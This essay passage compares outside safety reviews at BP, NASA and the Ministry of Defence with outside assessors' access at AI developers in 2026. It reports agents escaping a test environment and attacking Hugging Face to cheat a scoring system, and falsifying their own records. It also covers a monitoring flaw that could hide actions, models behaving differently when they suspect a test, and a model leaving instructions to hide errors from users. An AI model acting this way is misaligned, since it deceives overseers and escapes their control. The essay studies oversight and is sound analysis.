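Another limitation was that the panel's charter covered only BP's five American refineries, so the panel did not examine drilling. On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. The disaster killed 11 people and released about 4 million barrels of oil and gas, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report* (2025).

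Limiting the panel's review to refineries was reasonable in 2005, when the evidence of danger came from a refinery. But the panel traced some of the faults to executives and directors who were also responsible for drilling. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. Three years earlier, the panel had warned BP against treating low injury rates as evidence that it was preventing explosions. BP's directors could have applied that warning to their rigs without a second panel. A wider review might not have prevented the disaster, since BP's contractors also made serious mistakes.

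### Columbia and the return to flight

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, convened the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that day, with retired admiral Harold Gehman as its chair. O'Keefe amended the board's charter after members of Congress complained that it tied the board too closely to NASA.

About 400 NASA engineers helped the board, which read more than 30,000 documents and held over 200 formal interviews. Insulating foam had fallen from the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, but some NASA managers doubted that anything so light could have caused the accident. In one of the board's experiments, investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel at more than 500 miles an hour, and it made a hole about 16 inches wide. After that, few people disputed the board's account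 of the physical cause.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam. It made 29 recommendations, 15 of them to be completed before another shuttle flew, according to SpaceNews. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, said the agency would carry them out to the letter, Spaceflight Now reported. The 15 recommendations therefore worked like a condition of operation, but one that NASA had imposed on itself and could waive.

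On 13 June 2003, two months before the board reported, O'Keefe appointed the veteran astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey to lead an outside check of the work, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005). For each recommendation, the group quoted the board, explained how it interpreted the wording, described what NASA had done, and judged whether that was enough. The group did this verification before the decision to fly.

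In June 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group judged that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations. The three it had not fully met were to stop debris coming off the tank, to make the shuttle better able to survive a hit, and to develop a way for astronauts to repair damage in orbit (Astronomy's *Panel* (2005)). NASA had worked hard on all three, but they were technically very difficult. The group added that falling short on them did not mean the shuttle was unsafe. Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that part of its reasoning was that progress in preventing debris damage had made it less urgent to develop repairs.

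The group could only advise, so Michael Griffin, who had replaced O'Keefe that spring, had to decide whether to fly. NASA's engineers could not say precisely how dangerous ice falling from the tank might be, but senior managers judged the risk acceptable, and Griffin approved the flight.

Discovery took off on 26 July 2005. About two minutes later, a piece of foam weighing roughly a pound broke off the tank. It missed the shuttle, and the crew came home safely. The piece came from a foam ramp that NASA had left in place when it removed the one that destroyed Columbia. NASA suspended shuttle flights on 27 July, and no shuttle launched again for almost a year.

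The group was right that NASA had not solved the debris problem, but it should not have let progress on one unmet recommendation partly excuse the failure to meet another. If the foam had hit the wing, the crew would have needed the repair methods that NASA had not finished developing. But the cameras that the investigation board had asked for worked well and immediately showed NASA what had happened.

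Some of the group's members criticised NASA's work in an annex to the final report, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. The group delivered that report on 17 August, three weeks after the launch, and the criticism would have been far more useful to Griffin in June.

NASA flew the shuttles 22 more times after losing Columbia, without another fatal accident, before retiring them in 2011. This is weak evidence that the changes worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and even at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the later flights safely.

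### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher (Haddon-Cave, 2017). After a military inquiry into the crash, the defence secretary commissioned a review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister. He had no power to summon witnesses, but the Ministry of Defence cooperated.

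BP's panel had instructions not to assign blame. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, however, Haddon-Cave was instructed to assess where responsibility lay. He named and criticised ten people. The prospect of public blame can make witnesses less frank, but it also makes a report much harder for an organisation to ignore.

Haddon-Cave's harshest criticism in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) was of the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to show with evidence that something is safe enough to operate. BAE Systems and a team at the ministry drew it up, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The dangerous pipes had been there for decades, and a careful safety case would probably have exposed them. But the people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for some 30 years. When BAE Systems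 handed over its work, more than 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified, but it gave the ministry the impression that the job was finished, and QinetiQ failed to object properly.

The Nimrod had already passed a kind of outside check, but that check had become paperwork. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter, easily understood "risk cases" that the organisation would write itself. This is good advice for reviewers too, since readers can miss an unresolved danger in a long report just as they can in a safety case.

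The review also found that years of cuts and reorganisation had distracted the ministry from safety. The ministry flew the aircraft, paid for them and set its own safety rules, and no single official was clearly responsible for ensuring they were fit to fly. Haddon-Cave recommended a single regulator for all military aircraft.

The *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) made 84 recommendations, and Bob Ainsworth, the defence secretary, accepted 80 of them seven weeks after it came out. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened on 1 April 2010. The MAA External Audit Panel then compared what Haddon-Cave had asked for, what the minister had promised and what the new authority said it had done, and commented on each recommendation.

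The new authority is still part of the ministry, as India's accident investigators are of theirs, so it is less independent than a civil regulator. Ainsworth also refused to give it the job of clearing each type of aircraft for service. *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (Toy, 2014) lists this among the four rejected recommendations. But the authority is permanent and can set rules for every military aircraft. The ministry retired this model of Nimrod the day before the authority opened, so a review that had recommended only better pipes would have achieved almost nothing.

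| | BP's refineries | Columbia | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | BP, at an investigator's request | NASA's administrator | Defence secretary |
| Access to evidence | Voluntary; BP withheld some documents | Extensive, with help from NASA's engineers | Voluntary, with the ministry's cooperation |
| Who adopted the findings | BP's leaders | NASA's administrator | Defence secretary |
| Who verified the changes | A panel member, appointed by BP's board | A task group, appointed by NASA's administrator | An outside audit panel |
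| What happened next | OSHA's 2009 penalty; more expertise on the board | Foam fell again on the next flight | A new regulator within six months |

None of the reviewers in the table could stop the operator. NASA's reviewers had the most influence because everyone knew their verdict would come before a launch. Wilson's yearly reports were not tied to such a deadline, and BP's refineries kept running whatever he wrote.

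### What usually happens to recommendations

These three reviews are famous partly because they had results, so they probably make advisory reviews in general look more effective than they are. In 2024 a House of Lords committee examined what happens after British public inquiries, which ministers set up to investigate disasters and scandals. *The future for Public Inquiries* (Warwick, 2024) reports that only six of 68 inquiries since 1990 had received a full follow-up by a parliamentary committee. Inquiries made 2,625 recommendations between 1990 and 2017, and nobody kept a central record of what happened to them.

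A fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people in 2009, and the coroner recommended changes in 2013. The committee heard that if the government had made those changes, the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017, might never have happened (UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024)).

Inquiries under the Inquiries Act 2005 can take evidence on oath, but they cease to exist once they have reported. It is unclear whether the government has to reply. Lord Norton told the Lords that ministers must respond but need not explain a refusal in detail (Hansard's *Public Inquiries* (2025)). Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a think tank, had told the committee he chaired that ministers were not required to respond. On either account, any duty is weaker than the US transportation secretary's duty to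 respond to the NTSB.

In 2014 the committee's predecessor, also a Lords committee, made 33 recommendations on improving inquiries, and the government accepted 19. Ten years later, Norton said that as far as he could tell the government had implemented none of them. 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations* lists one as implemented, the creation of a central unit to keep the experience of past inquiries, but notes that one of the committee's expert witnesses had not heard of the unit.

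In at least one case, Australia has done better at getting a review's recommendations carried out. After bushfires killed 173 people in the state of Victoria in 2009, a royal commission recommended that an independent monitor report to the state's parliament on the progress of its other recommendations. Neil Comrie, a former police chief, became the monitor. Officials had to split each recommendation into separate actions, with a named person and a deadline for each. One agency reported that its new emergency control centres were ready, but Comrie's staff visited one and found that the equipment had not been installed, according to his testimony in the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). He said the agency's work improved dramatically once its managers realised that someone was checking.

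Victoria's Inspector-General for Emergency Management later counted 298 of the 315 actions as complete. Comrie's work was not the only reason, since the government had accepted the recommendations and the public was still angry about the fires. But his approach would be easy to copy, and it is the best way to keep an operator from judging its own work, as Boston's metro did after 2019.

The Lords committee nevertheless preferred a new joint committee of Parliament, which would follow up every inquiry and publish the status of each recommendation. A single committee could notice that several inquiries had made the same recommendation, which separate monitors might miss. Members of Parliament can also question ministers in public. They are much less likely to visit a control centre, though, so Parliament would do well to send inspectors too.

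In February 2025 the government accepted the committee's advice on running inquiries, but said the new committee was a matter for Parliament and would not commit to new laws (UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025)). It has since launched a public online record of recommendations made since 2024 and its progress on them. This helps outsiders ask questions, but the government writes the updates itself. In March 2026 a minister said a promised handbook on running inquiries would still appear "in due course" (Anderson (2026), in *Public Inquiries*).

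Addleshaw Goddard's *Why reform is needed* (2026) reported that a bill to make officials cooperate honestly with inquiries had not passed by April 2026. The bill would do more to help inquiries obtain evidence than to help anyone enforce their findings. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) concluded that the reforms so far would not solve the systemic problems.

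When asked about a legal duty to implement recommendations, the minister responsible replied that the government decides which ones it accepts (Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *Government*). It is reasonable to let ministers refuse, because otherwise an unelected chair could commit public money to a measure that no minister or voter had approved. But that doesn't excuse ministers for accepting a recommendation and then doing nothing, which ministers admitted often happens (Campbell and Thomas-Symonds (2025), in *Letter from The Rt Hon Sir Alan Campbell MP*).

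### Did the operators already mean to change?

A sceptic could say that advisory reviews seem to work only because operators accept recommendations they already meant to carry out. On this view, BP, NASA and the Ministry of Defence would have made most of the same changes without a review, and the reviewers only gave them a respectable reason for making them.

Some evidence suggests that a review without legal force is more likely to change an operator that already has its own reasons to act. BP had announced more staff and money for its refineries before the panel reported, and the panel described these plans as a major commitment if taken at face value. NASA badly wanted to fly again, and it listed safety improvements of its own that went beyond what the investigators had asked for. Research on Australian royal commissions by Michael Mintrom and colleagues suggests that governments carry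 out recommendations more easily when they fit existing policy (IPAA's *New policy influence research highlights clear lessons for practice*).

Operators don't always carry out the recommendations they accept, as they would if the sceptic were entirely right. The British government accepted 19 recommendations in 2014, evidently without a firm plan to carry them all out, and implemented one at most. NASA, by contrast, wanted a way to repair the shuttle in orbit and spent two years on it, but couldn't produce one in time. Recommendations also fail for reasons other than a refusal to learn, and *Left on the shelf* (Stark, 2020) identifies several by comparing inquiries in four countries.

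A better test is whether the operator did something it had previously refused to do, or something that reduced its own power. The Nimrod Review passes it more clearly than the other two. In May 2008 a coroner said that the Nimrod had never been airworthy and that the ministry should ground the fleet. Ainsworth, then the armed forces minister, rejected this and said the aircraft were safe to fly. Eighteen months later he accepted the Review, which found deep faults in how the ministry had judged the aircraft's safety, and agreed to create a regulator that could overrule his own commanders. He may already have been planning some reform, but probably nothing so drastic.

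BP's appointment of an outside monitor also partly passes the test, since few companies volunteer to pay someone to report on their failures for five years. The panel proposed the monitor, and the Chemical Safety Board had kept pressure on BP by publicly asking for the review. The vaguer recommendations on leadership and culture aren't evidence either way, because BP could have claimed to follow them whatever it did.

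An operator may fail to make a change even when it intends to. A study for Australia's royal commission on child abuse assessed 288 recommendations from 67 earlier inquiries. Governments and other bodies had fully implemented 48% of them, partly implemented 16% and not implemented 21%, according to the Child Abuse Royal Commission's *Royal Commission releases implementation report*. Many of the bodies that fell short had presumably been sincere when they promised to act. A review can help managers who already want the change by giving them a deadline, a budget request and a public commitment that their successors would be embarrassed to drop.

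## What have outside assessors been able to see and do at AI developers?

Outside assessors at AI developers have usually had much less access than BP's refinery panel, which interviewed hundreds of people and read a large volume of internal documents. Until 2026, these assessors mostly examined the companies' models.

A full review of an AI developer would examine how the company trains, uses, secures and monitors its models, as well as the models themselves. In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely, so a badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat. Employees then use the model inside the company, often before the public can. They increasingly use it as an *agent*, which carries out long tasks by itself with software tools and can do damage if the computers it runs on are badly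 secured or nobody is watching it. Reviewers would also check whether managers listen to employees who report a danger, and whether the company keeps to its own safety rules when it badly wants to release a product.

OpenAI has published a lot that reviewers could check. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and preventing misuse after release. OpenAI's written policy on raising concerns, including those about AI safety, forbids retaliation against employees who raise them. Outsiders can't tell from either document how well the company follows it.

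### Testing a model and reviewing a safety programme

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of its models. For example, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, when it was about to become one of OpenAI's main models. OpenAI gave METR the final version and another without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

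Tests like this are useful, but they can miss a lot about the company. The FAA would not have learned from a test flight that Boeing's workers were opening door plugs without recording it. Similarly, METR could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol for months without learning how securely OpenAI isolated its agents from one another, which turned out to matter within weeks.

### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

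In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study what the agents had done. The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Greenblatt was working under contract to METR.

The three investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data it gave them, and then to give them a more complete set. They spent six days there in total. Even at twelve hours a day, the three would have worked 216 hours on site, about a twentieth of the time the NRC's team spent at Maine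 Yankee.

The outside assessors received a copy of the message board that the agents had used to communicate, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The assessors could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

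The extra visits made a large difference because OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have left out agents whose role was less obvious. The later set of 1,196 came from a search for any agent that had used the message board. To test how complete their data was, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

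METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents were looking for a way to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

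Many agents also tried to falsify their own records because they assumed the scoring system would search them for cheating. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, which all appeared to the investigators to be small experiments. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without falsifying anything.

### How far to trust that investigation

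Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third wrote a misleadingly charitable account of an agent that had tried to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's systems.

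The investigators said they noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol deceiving them but could not rule it out. Using another company's model might have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's software read its confidential records. The numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, because the investigators could check them in several ways, but the accounts of what the agents intended are less certain.

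METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. An unpaid assessor who needs an invitation has an incentive to please the developer, though a weaker one than Gujarat's auditors had to please the factories.

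OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the authors paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. The authors stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

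The scope was a more serious limitation. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of its systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. The questions excluded how that behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, and whether the planned fixes were adequate.

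This was closer to a partial accident investigation than to an external safety review. OpenAI published its own report the same day, which METR had not seen beforehand and did not check. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside one was 91 (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had also brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and suggest improvements.

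Just before the team began work, METR published a post calling for deeper investigations than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

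### A review of one safeguard

Another exercise that summer was closer to a review of OpenAI's safety programme. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents for bad behaviour. They saw internal code and documents and could talk to some of the technical staff, though OpenAI had them accompanied on site. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

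Two people found these flaws in three weeks, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders examine safeguards as well as models. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed from it.

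### The four embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI said that outsiders could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

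On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer for a period, on agreed terms of access. The blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's terms for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro summarised their tasks in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model does what its developers intend.

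| Assessor | Task | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts, monitoring records | One run; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | OpenAI can withhold evidence on several grounds |
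| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Two of the assessors gave firm durations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, they will work about 4,000 hours, roughly as many as the NRC's team spent on site at Maine Yankee. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It and OpenAI intend to follow this with a longer assessment in early 2027.

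These four organisations are serious, and they will see things that outsiders have rarely seen. But as thezvi pointed out, none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's second assessment may come closest, because OpenAI plans to include information on how test results affect its decisions to release models. For now, OpenAI has invited outsiders to study its models, its training and some of its tests, but not the managers who decide what to do about the results.

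### Talking to employees

Altman's promise and the eventual terms differ most in access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She said none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She argued that reviewers learn from employees what they are missing.

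Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

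At the Millstone nuclear plant, employees could take a concern directly to the outside consultants. An OpenAI engineer who thinks managers are ignoring a danger has no comparable route to Apollo. This is a flaw in a safety review, because the people with the most worrying information are often the least willing to have their employer told.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

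OpenAI also has a reasonable worry about trade secrets. CNA reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. This worry can justify requiring assessors to use company laptops and keeping them off projects they don't need to see. It is a weaker reason for telling managers which employees have approached the assessors, because confidentiality agreements already bind the assessors.

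### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can withhold evidence from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to OpenAI's intellectual property. These grounds are broad, but OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain publicly how the restrictions limited its work. METR and Redwood could not do this after their review of the monitoring system. Apollo plans two reports, one on what training encourages and the other on tests, internal use and detection.

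Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will receive the full, unredacted report.

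The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap, because such a model drove most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed the same kind of behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public. The committee is a useful addition because its members can question OpenAI's managers about a finding the company would rather keep quiet. But they are part of OpenAI's own governance, and outsiders won't know whether they acted.

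Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticised the company for setting different terms for each assessor and keeping the final say over much of the work. It pointed out that in October METR had described a better arrangement, in which outsiders would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

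Transluce's access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's, as Transluce itself said, but the terms are better than those of most earlier outside tests, and OpenAI might widen them. Transluce presumably agreed to start because it expected to learn something and to negotiate from a stronger position later.

### Apollo's complaint

The arrangement came under strain within three weeks, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly in early December that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

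Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company initially planned to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during talks. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, the transcripts and the monitors, had contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused.

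Both men could be describing the same offer, because OpenAI's largest run may contain an enormous amount of data and still be one stage in the training of one model. Whether that is enough depends on the four claims Apollo has to assess: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not happened in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Records of one training stage bear mostly on the first claim and perhaps the last, and they can't show what models have done while OpenAI's employees were using them.

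Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion. Such a report would embarrass OpenAI, and that prospect gives Apollo some bargaining power. It is also the main protection in the agreement, since Apollo can publish why it couldn't reach a conclusion.

### The three dismissals

Between Altman's promise and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and were ostensibly dismissed for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the attack.

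Korbak later called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating over this when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

No one can judge whether the dismissals were fair without the evidence. A company can reasonably dismiss someone who gives away secrets, and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. Fair or not, the dismissals give former colleagues who are unsure what counts as improper sharing a good reason to say less to an assessor. None of OpenAI's four assessors is responsible for investigating complaints of retaliation, whereas Millstone's consultants were.

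### Anthropic's proposal

Amodei's proposal went further on access than OpenAI's terms. He wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would see as much as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. The evaluators' task would also differ, because Amodei wanted AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models, and evaluators inside each company would confirm that the slowdown was real. They would need to see what the company was training and what its managers had decided, which would bring their work closer to reviewing a safety programme.

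Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports objections from two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thought a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, expected redactions to be a political and commercial matter, whatever the rules said.

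Chiodo's position seems too strict. A report on how to get past a developer's security shouldn't be published in full, and even the investigation of the BP refineries had to leave some documents alone. It would be better to let someone other than the developer settle disputed redactions. Transluce's arrangement partly meets this standard by sending the unredacted report to a committee, although the committee belongs to OpenAI.

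Both critics also worried about capture. Evaluators who work inside a company make friends there and then find it harder to write a damaging report. Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for cultural capture. Short postings reduce this danger but leave less time to learn how the company works. Rotating the assessors every year or two, as Gujarat's court did with factory auditors, would be a sensible compromise.

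### Who pays the assessors, and how many there are

METR and Transluce are nonprofits, and neither takes a fee from OpenAI for this kind of work, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and lends it equipment and office space. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so it has commercial interests in the same industry.

Goodfire, a private company, is badly placed to act as a public check on Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and according to a report in The Information that thezvi cited, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. It may do excellent work, and its tools for looking inside a model are useful to the engineers who train one, but its role at OpenAI looks more like technical consulting.

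The small size of assessors' teams may limit them as much as their funding does. Nobody could expect three people to review the work of a company with thousands of employees, and even Apollo's team of six is small. Chiodo argued that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit a job that none of its members understands. Few people have that expertise, and AI developers can usually pay them more than a nonprofit can.

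AI tools can make up some of the difference, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, but Mother Jones quoted Greenblatt as saying that the output of his AI analysts was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The tools also made the investigators dependent on OpenAI, which supplied the model and free credits and limited how fast they could use the model. They were able to get through the data because OpenAI raised those limits tenfold.

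### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can justify. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of an AI system over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. The scale is separate from the levels of authority, which concern who can make the operator change, so a developer could undergo the most rigorous audit and still ignore its findings.

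The proposal defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much of this access but did not try to confirm OpenAI's claims or judge its practices, so their investigation probably falls outside the scale. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol was even narrower.

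Apollo's pilot is a better fit, because Apollo has four specific claims to assess and a fixed period to assess them. If it gets enough evidence, it might reach the lowest level for those claims. None of the current arrangements is near the top of the scale, because OpenAI chooses or approves the evidence in all of them and none is continuous. The paper that proposed the scale had concluded that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features that are standard in older industries.

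### What full access might still not show

An AI model may behave differently when an assessor is watching. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo studied *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

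But the models often noted in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added similar ones, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests, and might not carry over to ordinary use.

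In August 2026, Transluce found a related effect by keeping tasks the same but varying whom the model appeared to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length with people who seemed to work at an AI developer. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. An embedded assessor working on a company laptop might look like an employee to the model, and so see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

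OpenAI explains in its guidance on evaluations that an agent's performance depends on the software around the model, including its tools and how it recovers from mistakes. Assessors who have the model but not the company's own setup may be testing a system that nobody at the company uses.

Chiodo proposes sampling what models do when nothing suggests that anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that such samples can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Both are right. The Hugging Face transcripts recorded behaviour that no outside tester had provoked, but the investigators saw them only after the attack. Even real records can mislead, as the falsified entries showed. UA.News reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had also begun leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

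Assessors can avoid part of the difficulty by testing the safeguards directly. They can check whether a test environment blocks access to the internet, or whether a monitor catches a forbidden action they have planted, without having to predict the model's behaviour. METR and Redwood did this kind of work in their three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system. These tests need access to code and engineers more than to the model, and someone can repeat them after the company says it has fixed the fault.

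## Who could compel an AI developer to act on a review's findings?

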